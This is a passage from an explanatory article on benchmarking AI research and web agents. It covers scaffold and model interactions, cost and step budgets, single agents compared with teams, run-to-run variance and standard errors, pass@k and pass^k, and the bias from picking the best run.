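Sometimes a tester can't keep the tools fixed because they are part of the scaffold. If one scaffold includes a PDF reader and another doesn't, comparing them shows which works better, but not why. To find out whether the reader made the difference, the tester would have to add it to the other scaffold and run the tasks again.

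Testing every model with every scaffold is also expensive. Five models, four scaffolds and 200 tasks require 4,000 runs. In *Odysseys*, a 100-step run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $2.50. At that price, running each combination once would cost $10,000.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 on nine benchmarks covering web tasks, coding, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. Earlier published results were hard to compare because researchers had tested at least four of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

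Most combinations ran only once, and some never ran because they would have cost too much. Testing Claude Opus 4.1 on the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, for instance, would have cost an estimated $20,000.

The clearest comparison of web scaffolds uses Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The tasks, such as applying filters in an online shop, test navigation more than research. Kapoor and colleagues ran them with two scaffolds. SeeAct works from screenshots, and Browser-Use controls a browser through an automation program.

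| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 42.3% | 32.0% | +10.3 |
| o3, medium effort | 39.0% | 29.0% | +10.0 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 32.0% | 20.0% | +12.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% | −6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | −3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% | −10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% | −2.3 |

GPT-5 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 14 points with SeeAct and lost to it by 6 with Browser-Use. Yet SeeAct led Browser-Use by an average of only 1.5 points across these seven models. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that OpenAI models do better with SeeAct and Claude models with Browser-Use, but GPT-4.1 is an exception. Some of the differences are also small, such as Claude Sonnet 4's 3.3 points, which amount to ten tasks and could easily be luck in a single run.

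On *GAIA*, the choice of scaffold changed which model came first. Kapoor and colleagues tested the 165 public questions with Open Deep Research, a research scaffold from Hugging Face. GPT-5 scored highest, with 62.8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort scored 35.8%. They also tested some models with their own general-purpose scaffold, where the same Claude model scored 64.2% and Claude Opus 4 at high effort scored 64.8%, the highest score with either scaffold.

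The main analysis concludes that specialised scaffolds are substantially more accurate than general-purpose ones, based mainly on evidence from coding and from reproducing scientific papers. It leaves out the general-purpose scaffold's *GAIA* results because that scaffold was not run with every model. On *GAIA*, the general-purpose scaffold did better in six of the nine cases where both scaffolds ran with the same model and effort setting. The conclusion may therefore not apply to web research.

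Another *GAIA* result looks like a technical fault. With Open Deep Research, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6%, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 28.5%. Kapoor and colleagues warn that if an agent exceeds a provider's rate limit and fails without reporting the error, the test counts the failure as a wrong answer. They don't attribute this drop to such failures, but the possibility is a good reason to investigate an implausible score before ranking models.

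The third web benchmark, AssistantBench, consists of questions that take a person several minutes of browsing to answer. When run with Browser-Use on 33 of these tasks, o3 scored 38.8%, GPT-5 35.2% and Claude Opus 4.1 7.3%. The task prompt includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the right information. Part of its low score therefore reflects how it interpreted the prompt.

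Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. According to their tables, accuracy was lower with higher effort in 17 cases, equal in 4 and higher in 15. Their abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 cases reported in the body of the paper include the 4 ties. In the 12 cases on web benchmarks, accuracy was lower in 5, equal in 1 and higher in 6. Higher effort therefore did not consistently improve accuracy, but it did not usually reduce it either.

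Later tests confirm that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered test by Starace that ran five models with three scaffolds on *GAIA*. Changing the scaffold shifted a model's score by up to 28 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could reverse the ranking of models. *SciWorkBench* (November 2026) tested four models on scientific work, each in both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently better.

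### Commercial products against a simple agent

A commercial research product combines a model with a scaffold that outsiders can't inspect or change, so it can't be included in a grid that pairs each model with each scaffold. Bosse and colleagues could only compare whole products with agents of their own, which combined known models with the ReAct loop. In spring 2025, they tested eleven products on the 66 *Deep Research Bench* tasks that did not require blocking a web page.

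ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary web search did best. It beat both OpenAI Deep Research, a product built for research that also ran on a version of o3, and the researchers' own o3 agent. Bosse and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to check its answers before finishing. They suspect that a hidden system prompt encouraged thoroughness and that OpenAI had trained o3 to use its internal search tool.

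Among other companies' products, Perplexity's standard Pro beat its Deep Research, but Gemini Deep Research did noticeably better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, and Claude's research mode did slightly better than Claude 3.7 with search. Bosse and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's extra training for Deep Research brought limited benefits on tasks with clear criteria for success. Users may still prefer OpenAI's Deep Research for longer introductions to unfamiliar subjects, which earn no credit on these tasks.

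The comparison has several weaknesses. Each product attempted each task only once, while the researchers' agents had two attempts. The 66 tasks cover eight categories, so a product's average in one category is based on only about eight answers. A few lucky or unlucky searches could change it a lot. Bosse and colleagues are not confident that ChatGPT's lead over their o3 agent would hold in a larger sample.

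More runs would not solve the other problems. The products had different tools, and Claude's web search apparently couldn't read PDFs. OpenAI Deep Research always asked a clarifying question, and the researchers replied "You decide". A user who gave a real answer might have got better results. The researchers used a second prompt to put each product's answer into the required format. One product found 19 web addresses but included only 17 in the formatted answer. The researchers corrected the errors they noticed but may have missed others.

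These results were useful to someone choosing between the products in 2025, but they can't show whether ChatGPT did better because of its prompt, its search tool or its version of o3.

### Steps, tokens and money

An agent with a larger budget can try more queries, read more pages and check more claims, so its score also depends on where the tester set the limit. Plotting accuracy against the number of searches, tokens or dollars is more informative than reporting a single score, because the agent that does best on a small budget may not do best on a large one.

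*Odysseys* has 200 tasks. The researchers assembled 90 from people's browsing histories, wrote 30 themselves and had a language model generate the other 80. One task asks for a spreadsheet of ten New York surgeons whose official profiles mention certain knee operations, with each profile left open in a tab. A model grader checks an average of six criteria per task. The models in the table date from early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

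| Model | Tasks with every criterion met | Average share of criteria met | Average steps | Score per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 68.9% | 81.3 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 55.4% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 49.8% | 80.4 | 0.79% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 38.4% | 41.7 | 1.12% |

The models completed almost no tasks in the first 15 steps. The share of completed tasks rose steadily between about 20 and 70 steps, then more slowly after about 80. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 100-step limit on 39% of tasks, often because it kept gathering information and never produced the document. It completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues raised the limit to 200 steps, but a much weaker Qwen model did not benefit. A low step limit can therefore make the gap between a strong and a weak model look smaller than it is.

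To measure efficiency, Jang and colleagues divide the share of criteria met on each task, $s_i$, by the number of steps, $n_i$, and average the results over all $N$ tasks:

$$\text{score per step} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i}{n_i}.$$

An agent that meets 90% of the criteria in 90 steps scores 1% per step, while one that meets 40% in 20 steps scores 2%, although it leaves most of the task undone. This is why GPT-5.4-mini scores higher on this measure than Claude Opus 4.6, despite completing less than a quarter as many tasks. Score per step is useful for comparing agents that achieve about the same result, but not for deciding which agent is better overall.

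Cost per task has a clearer meaning for users. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 for all 300 tasks, while GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and scored two points higher. Kapoor and colleagues identify the agents on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other agent beats on both cost and accuracy. On AssistantBench, these were o4-mini at low effort (28.1% for $9) and o3 (38.8% for $15). GPT-5 cost more than o3 ($42) and scored lower (35.2%). Prices change quickly, though, and o3's has fallen by 80% since its release, so a tester should also report tokens.

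The scaffold can affect how many turns an agent takes even when it hardly affects the quality of its work. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna four interfaces to the web and ran each benchmark's tests at the same time. On *DeepResearch Bench*, which grades reports against a reference, the four scores ranged only from 0.527 to 0.534. But across the study's two deep-research benchmarks, the average number of turns per task ranged from 17.6 to 52.4.

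Success rates for the same interfaces varied widely on a set of *WebArena* tasks, from 26.4% to 67.9%. The choice of scaffold can therefore seem unimportant on one benchmark and decisive on another. The researchers' own interface scored highest on all six benchmarks, but they tested only one model, so the results don't show whether it would also suit others.

### One agent or a team

A lead agent with sub-agents can run several searches at once and keep the page text from each separate. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, from June 2025, reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 40% to 76% would be about that large. In one example, the team found the board members of all the technology companies in the S&P 500, while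 the single agent ran slow, sequential searches and failed.

The team also had a larger token budget. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes Anthropic as saying that an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp. The team may therefore have done better mostly because it used more tokens, and Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem.

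Results depend on the model as well as the number of tokens. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent using multiple AI agents*, switching to Claude Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

A fairer test gives the single agent as many tokens as the team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both equal reasoning budgets on questions that require several linked facts, and single agents matched or beat teams. The paper attributes this to agents losing information when they pass their findings to one another. These were reasoning tasks rather than live web research, where a team has the added advantage that no single agent's context has to hold hundreds of pages.

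*DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) compares single agents with teams on research tasks, using the same models and search tools. In the paper's own system, also called DAGent, a lead model creates a few sub-tasks at a time. Each sub-agent returns an answer with its confidence and remaining doubts, and the lead model uses these to decide what to search for next. An older system, Flash-Searcher, plans the whole task at the start and revises the plan later. The table compares both systems with a single ReAct agent that has a context limit of 109,000 tokens. All three use a smaller and a larger Qwen3 model.

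| Agent | *BrowseComp-Plus*, 32B model | *BrowseComp-Plus*, 235B model | *GAIA*, 32B model | *GAIA*, 235B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ReAct agent | 31.3% | 52.0% | 39.8% | 57.3% |
| Flash-Searcher | 38.7% | 52.7% | 44.7% | 55.3% |
| DAGent | 47.3% | 61.3% | 55.3% | 63.1% |

With the smaller model, Flash-Searcher clearly beat the single agent on both benchmarks. With the larger one, it was less than a point ahead on *BrowseComp-Plus* and two points behind on *GAIA*. DAGent led with both models, but its lead was also smaller with the larger one.

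These teams did not have the same total token limit as the single agent. Each sub-task was limited to 32,000 tokens, but a team could create many sub-tasks. With the smaller model, DAGent used an average of 1.2 million input and output tokens per *BrowseComp-Plus* task. The results therefore can't show how much of DAGent's lead came from teamwork and how much from using more tokens.

A comparison within DAGent is more informative. Liu and colleagues changed only its planning, so that it planned the whole task in advance. This version used 40% more tokens on *BrowseComp-Plus* but scored 5.3 points lower, because more of its effort went into searches that didn't contribute to the answer. On *GAIA*, it used 29% more tokens and scored 4.8 points lower. A team's score therefore depends on how it divides its work as well as how many tokens it uses.

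### One common scaffold or the best one for each model

Researchers disagree about how much effort a tester should put into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. A tester can run every model in one simple scaffold, or look for the prompts, tools and budget that work best for each.

Bosse and colleagues chose a common ReAct loop and short prompts. They say their results hold only "under low elicitation" and accept that other prompts might produce much better results. Their setup still includes some help. Before each run, a model picks useful tips from a prepared list, and, according to Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench* page, the instructions call for answers that are as comprehensive as possible.

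Testing models with the same scaffold shows what happens when a developer replaces one model with another and changes nothing else. It also prevents a company from gaining an advantage by spending months on its own scaffold. But a shared scaffold isn't necessarily neutral, as SeeAct and Browser-Use show. A model trained to use particular tools may be at a disadvantage in a scaffold without them.

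*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Someone who wants to know how well the model can do with a good scaffold needs the higher figure. So does someone assessing whether a model could do something dangerous, since a low score might only mean that the tester used a poor scaffold.

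Testing each model with its best scaffold has problems too. Developers know their own models and can spend more on them than an outsider can. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that draws largely on coding benchmarks, found that companies' own results were 2–4% higher than the best open-source ones and attributed the difference to the companies' scaffolds. If a tester tries ten scaffolds with one model and two with another, the first model has more chances of a good result. Choosing the best scaffold after seeing the scores also rewards luck. *Harness-Bench* avoids this by using some tasks to choose a scaffold for each model and others to measure the benefit.

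How much the choice of scaffold matters may depend on the task and the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, differences between models explained 2.7% of the variation in success on individual tasks, while differences between scaffolds explained 0.3%. If about half of the runs succeeded, the typical spread in success rate would be about eight percentage points between models and three between scaffolds. Scaffolds had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. A small average effect on success also doesn't rule out large effects on particular models, as Online Mind2Web showed.

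Complex scaffolds may also matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that a more elaborate coding scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 9.6 points over a minimal one, but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 4.1. Among DeepSeek models, however, the middle generation benefited most, perhaps because the oldest model couldn't use the extra features and the newest didn't need them.

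A company that wants to replace only the model in its research scaffold should test the candidates in that scaffold. If it can change the scaffold too, it should build the best scaffold it can for each model, with the same limits on development time and spending per task, and compare the resulting agents.

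## Telling ability from luck with repeated runs

Even when two agents have the same tools, budget and tasks, the weaker one can score higher by luck, meaning the variation in results when the same agent repeats the same task. An agent's ability on a task is the share of attempts that would succeed if it repeated the task many times, and a single run is one random draw.

### How identical runs come apart

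A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and usually picks each one at random from several likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but rounding errors vary with how the computer groups requests, so two runs can still differ.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary between repeated runs. They ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between two runs (from the 5th token to the 56th for one agent) but didn't make the scores vary less. The first difference typically came within the first 1% of the run. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were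 the same. The agent then planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

A search engine can magnify such small differences. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in a query with a synonym, or added or deleted a keyword, and the results often became much less similar in meaning. In one example, an agent tried the same question twice with different but sensible keywords. One search turned up the word "plankton", which led to the answer in the next step. The other found nothing useful, and that attempt never reached the answer.

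The live web adds variation unrelated to the model. Search rankings change between runs, and *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) also lists timeouts, slow pages and occasional server errors. Using a frozen copy of the web removes most of this variation, but the agent's own behavior still varies between runs.

*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) traced where repeated runs of an agent first differ. The agent answered 739 questions about product documentation ten times each, and a model grader judged that the answers differed in about a quarter of all pairs of runs. In 43.9% of those pairs, the runs first diverged in their searches, most often in how many queries the agent sent at once in its first search. In only 18.0% did the runs search in the same way and then write different answers. These percentages depend on how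 similar two queries must be to count as the same, and the researchers tried only one set of thresholds. Still, the results suggest that a tester who wants less variation should look at how the agent plans its searches before looking at how it writes.

### Two agents that both score 50%

Suppose two agents take a benchmark of 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 50 tasks and fails the rest. The erratic agent has an even chance of solving each task. After one run per task, both have about 50 passes, so the results don't show which agent is which.

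A second run distinguishes the steady agent from the erratic one. The steady agent repeats all 100 results, while the erratic agent repeats only about half. After five runs, the steady agent has passed 50 tasks every time, and the erratic agent has done so on about three. Users can learn which tasks to give the steady agent. They have to check every answer from the erratic agent, but can get a right answer to almost any task by trying again.

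Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, express this difference as a number. If $p$ is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

$$(2p - 1)^2.$$

The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent would score close to 0 over many runs, but would average 0.2 with five runs per task because chance alone makes some tasks look consistent.

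Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 *GAIA* tasks. Accuracy rose over that period, but consistency stayed low even among the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which they attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that the consistency formula gives full marks to an agent that fails a task every time, so a weak model gains from tasks far beyond its ability. Outcome consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

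### More runs or more tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. A score then has two sources of error. The sample may be unusually easy or hard for the agent, and the agent may be lucky or unlucky on the tasks in it. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the agent's ability between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance of its results within a task, from run to run. With $n$ tasks and $k$ runs of each, the variance of the mean score is

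$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}.$$

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the agent's true average over the whole pool. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

The steady agent has $\sigma_b^2 = 0.25$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0$, while the erratic agent has $\sigma_b^2 = 0$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.25$. With one run on each of 100 tasks, both have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/100} = 0.05$. Ten runs per task reduce the erratic agent's standard error to 0.016 but leave the steady agent's at 0.05, because the steady agent gets the same score each time it repeats a task.

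When every result is right or wrong, the two variances add up to at most 0.25, which happens at an average score of 50%. The largest possible standard error with one run per task is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{8}} \approx 0.18 \text{ for 8 tasks}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{89}} \approx 0.05 \text{ for 89 tasks}.$$

The corresponding 95% intervals are about ±0.35 and ±0.10. The 2024 study by Mühlbacher and colleagues used eight tasks and single runs. Partial credit probably kept its standard errors below 0.18, but the scores of its two best combinations of model and scaffold were only 0.07 apart. The 89 tasks of *Deep Research Bench* are a large improvement but still too few to separate agents whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

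Data in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) show how little extra runs can add. GPT-5 with web search attempted each of 86 medium-difficulty *GAIA* questions 64 times. It averaged 54.2%, and the paper's figures imply a variance of about 0.187 between tasks and 0.064 between runs of the same task.

| Design | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 86 questions, 1 run each | 86 | 5.4 points |
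| 86 questions, 64 runs each | 5,504 | 4.7 points |
| 172 similar questions, 1 run each | 172 | 3.8 points |

Doubling the number of questions would help more than running each one 64 times, because extra runs shrink only the second term of the formula, while extra tasks shrink both. With a fixed number of attempts, a tester gets the most precise average by spreading them over as many tasks as possible. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead ran one coding task 52 times for each pairing it tested. That design can show how much outcomes vary on that task, but not how an agent does on others.

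Counting each attempt as a separate task makes repeated runs look more informative than they are. For the 5,504 attempts above, this mistake gives a standard error of 0.7 points, about a seventh of the correct figure. Miller warns against it. Mustahsan and colleagues include the faulty formula in their paper, although their interval for these questions, 44.9% to 63.5%, is wide enough to be correct. The problem seems to be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small.

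Related tasks cause a similar error. In Miller's example, a reading test had 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Research benchmarks with several tasks from one article or dataset need the same correction.

A company that cares only about its own 89 recurring research tasks doesn't need to generalise to others, so it can drop the first term of the formula and consider only the variation between runs. Rerunning a benchmark on the same tasks also measures only this variation. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent's score ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% over ten runs of the same 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The standard error for one run would be about 1.9 points if it also included the variation from the choice of tasks.

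Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to reduce luck. It changes the agent, and Miller shows that it can turn variation within tasks into variation between them. Suppose a model answers one yes/no question correctly 60% of the time and another 40%. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. The results would vary less from run to run, but the average would depend more on which questions the tester chose. Temperature zero can also lower the score, as it did for one coding agent whose average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

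### How much web agents vary

When results are scored right or wrong, two runs of the same task disagree with probability $2\sigma_w^2$, averaged over tasks. This probability is 0 for the steady agent and 50% for the erratic one. The table applies this formula to the variances from Mustahsan and colleagues, who ran every question 64 times in October 2025. FRAMES is a set of questions that require information from several documents. Both models had web search, and stronger models have since replaced them.

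| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GAIA*, level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| *GAIA*, level 2 (86) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| *GAIA*, level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
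| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

These agents were much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, but a single run was still unrepresentative on many tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini deep research agent, which ran eight times per question, was similar. Judging from its figures, two runs disagreed on roughly 18% of GAIA questions and 13% of FRAMES questions.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)$. Mustahsan and colleagues treat it as a measure of consistency and recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. But the correlation can rise even when runs disagree more often. On level 3, it doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and the researchers conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent. Yet two runs of GPT-5 disagreed about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o. The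 correlation rose because GPT-4o failed nearly every question, whereas GPT-5 could solve some and not others, which greatly increased the variance between tasks. The probability that two runs disagree measures luck more directly.

Variance between attempts tends to be highest for agents that succeed about half the time, because an agent near 0% or 100% has little room to vary. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, found this pattern when it repeated some tasks three times. The two leading agents solved about half of their tasks and had an average variance of 0.125 between attempts, compared with 0.054 for two cheaper agents.

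Time limits and inconsistent grading can also cause some of this variation. Mustahsan and colleagues counted a run as wrong if it took more than 120 seconds, and they did not check whether their model grader was consistent. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with images and tools, measured the grader's variation separately. Grading the same traces three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two models. Repeating the whole test gave 1.21 and 0.70 points for configurations of the same two models. A tester can separate the grader's variation from the agent's by saving the traces and grading some of them more than once.

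Long reports can vary far more than short answers. In April 2026, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times (*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*). For each pair of reports, they divided the number of items found in both by the number found in at least one. The median overlap was 0.12 for named entities, such as organisations, products and hacker groups, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report had 79 citations, so two reports had about two in common.

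The overlap was highest for hacker groups and countries, of which there are relatively few to mention, and close to zero for security products and techniques. By the tenth report, new names were still appearing at about the same rate for most types of entity. This was only one prompt. Low overlap also doesn't mean that any of the reports was bad, because different pages can support the same claim. But a rubric that gives points for particular products or techniques could give these reports quite different scores, even though the same agent wrote them.

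### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Two agents usually find many of the same tasks easy or hard, so comparing them on the same tasks can remove much of the error. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks once, with these results.

| | Agent B right | Agent B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A right** | 40 | 12 |
| **Agent A wrong** | 6 | 42 |

Agent A scores 52% and Agent B 46%. If they had attempted separate samples of 100 tasks, the standard error of the six-point difference would be

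$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48 + 0.46 \times 0.54}{100}} \approx 0.071.$$

On the same tasks, the tester can subtract B's result from A's on each one. The difference is 0 on 82 tasks, 1 on 12 and −1 on 6, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18 - 0.06^2}{100}} \approx 0.042.$$

Testing A and B on separate samples would require nearly three times as many tasks for the same precision. Even when both agents attempt the same tasks, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −2 to 14 points, so B could still be the better agent.

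Repeated runs are more useful here than for a single agent's score. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the difficulty that both agents share but not their luck, so luck makes up more of the remaining error. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of a whole benchmark each agent needs. If $s$ is the standard deviation of an agent's overall score between runs and $d$ is the true difference between the agents, then the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

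$$k \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2}.$$

With their typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs and a one-point difference takes 36. A smaller benchmark needs more runs. With 89 right-or-wrong tasks and a within-task variance of 0.09, about what GPT-5 had on level 3 of *GAIA*, $s$ would be 3.2 points. A five-point difference would take 7 runs and a two-point difference 40. These runs show only which agent is better on the benchmark's own tasks. Showing that it is also better on other tasks may require adding tasks to the benchmark, however many runs there are.

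Most published comparisons of web agents have too few runs by this standard. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that two runs per agent on so few tasks make rigorous statistics difficult.

A leaderboard can also produce false alarms because it compares many agents at once. If sixteen agents were equally good, testing each of their 120 pairs with a 5% risk of a false alarm would still find a "significant" difference in about six. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore corrects for the number of pairs when it compares models on the same questions.

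### One success or success every time

Repeated runs also allow scores that reflect how people will use an agent. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ in each run, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a pass@3 of $1 - 0.3^3 \approx 0.97$ and a pass^3 of $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$.

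Pass@k suits tasks where someone can easily recognise a right answer, such as identifying an obscure novel from facts that take minutes to check. The user can run the agent three times and keep the answer that fits. Pass@k is misleading when nobody can tell which answer is right. It also rewards guessing, which evaluators can detect only by reading the traces. Pass^k suits work that nobody checks, such as a weekly table of prices that goes straight to customers. The ordinary average across runs is the right measure for someone who runs the agent once and reads the answer.

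A tester can't calculate either measure from an agent's average score. The steady and erratic agents both average 50%, but the steady agent has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 0.5, while the erratic agent has 0.875 and 0.125. The tester has to estimate the measures for each task and then average them. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $m$ runs of a task, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}.$$

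These formulas give the fraction of all possible sets of $k$ recorded runs in which at least one run succeeded (pass@k) or all of them did (pass^k). For example, with seven successes in ten runs and $k = 3$, there are 120 possible sets. One consists entirely of failures and 35 entirely of successes, so pass@3 is $119/120 \approx 0.99$ and pass^3 is $35/120 \approx 0.29$.

In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the DeepSWE-preview model averaged 34.4% with one scaffold. Its chance of solving a task at least once in five runs (pass@5) was 52.9%, and its chance of solving it in all five (pass^5) was 15.5%. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, these figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The model therefore solved some tasks reliably and many almost never.

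Gupta, Bhatia and Li report the same measures for finding the right page of documentation. Their agent found it in 61.5% of runs, in at least one of ten runs for 69.4% of questions, and in all ten for 50.9%. All ten runs missed the right page for nearly a third of the questions, and repeating the search is unlikely to help much with these. The agent may sometimes have found the answer on another page, which this measure doesn't count.

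### Picking the best result afterwards

Luck becomes a bias when a tester tries several versions of an agent and reports only the best result. Suppose four scaffolds each give a model a 0.3 chance of solving a task, independently of one another. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 \approx 0.76.$$

Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of solving each task with each of four scaffolds. If the tester picks the best scaffold for each task after seeing the results, the model scores 0.76 on average, although its expected score with any single scaffold is 0.3. A model that always solves the same 30% of tasks with every scaffold would still score 0.3. Picking the best result therefore inflates the scores of erratic models, especially those given more attempts. With two scaffolds instead of four, the erratic model would average only 0.51.

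In the 2024 study, o1-preview came out ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by this method, which Mühlbacher and colleagues describe as running every scaffold and picking the best result with "a little bit of oversight". The method is realistic only if the user can tell which answer is best. Some of the gain may be real, because different scaffolds can suit different tasks, but one run per combination isn't enough to distinguish this from luck.

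The bias is smaller if the tester chooses one scaffold for the whole benchmark, because much of the luck averages out over the tasks. If four scaffolds are equally good, the highest of their scores is on average about one standard deviation too high, which would be about 3.3 points on the 89-task benchmark above. Running the chosen scaffold again and reporting only the new score removes this bias. Testing it on new tasks, as *Harness-Bench* does, is better still.

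Selection can also happen within a single run. When ChatGPT offered two answers to choose from, Bosse and colleagues "always picked the right one", which may mean the right-hand answer or the correct one. If it means the correct one, ChatGPT had two chances on some tasks, which could have contributed to its first place among the commercial products.

Retries are fair if they don't depend on the answer key. *Glasseek* (2026) lets its agent restart a BrowseComp question up to four times, but only after an attempt uses all 500 turns without giving a final answer. The first final answer counts, even if it is wrong. The agent scored 54.5% on its first attempts and 61.6% with restarts. A user could apply the same rule without knowing any answers, so the higher score is a fair measure of the agent with restarts. This holds as long as the other agents in the comparison are allowed the same restarts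 and the agent's cost includes the failed attempts.

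## What traces reveal: earned, guessed and leaked answers

An agent can pass a task in every run without doing any research. The answer to *GAIA*'s question about the acne trial is 90. An agent might give that number because its model memorized the registry entry in training, because it guessed, because an unreliable blog post happened to have the right figure, or because someone had posted the benchmark's answers online. The grader marks all four as correct. To tell them apart, a tester has to read the trace or run the task again under different conditions.

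| Where the answer came from | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | Run the model on the same task without tools | A model may recall an answer only after a search reminds it |
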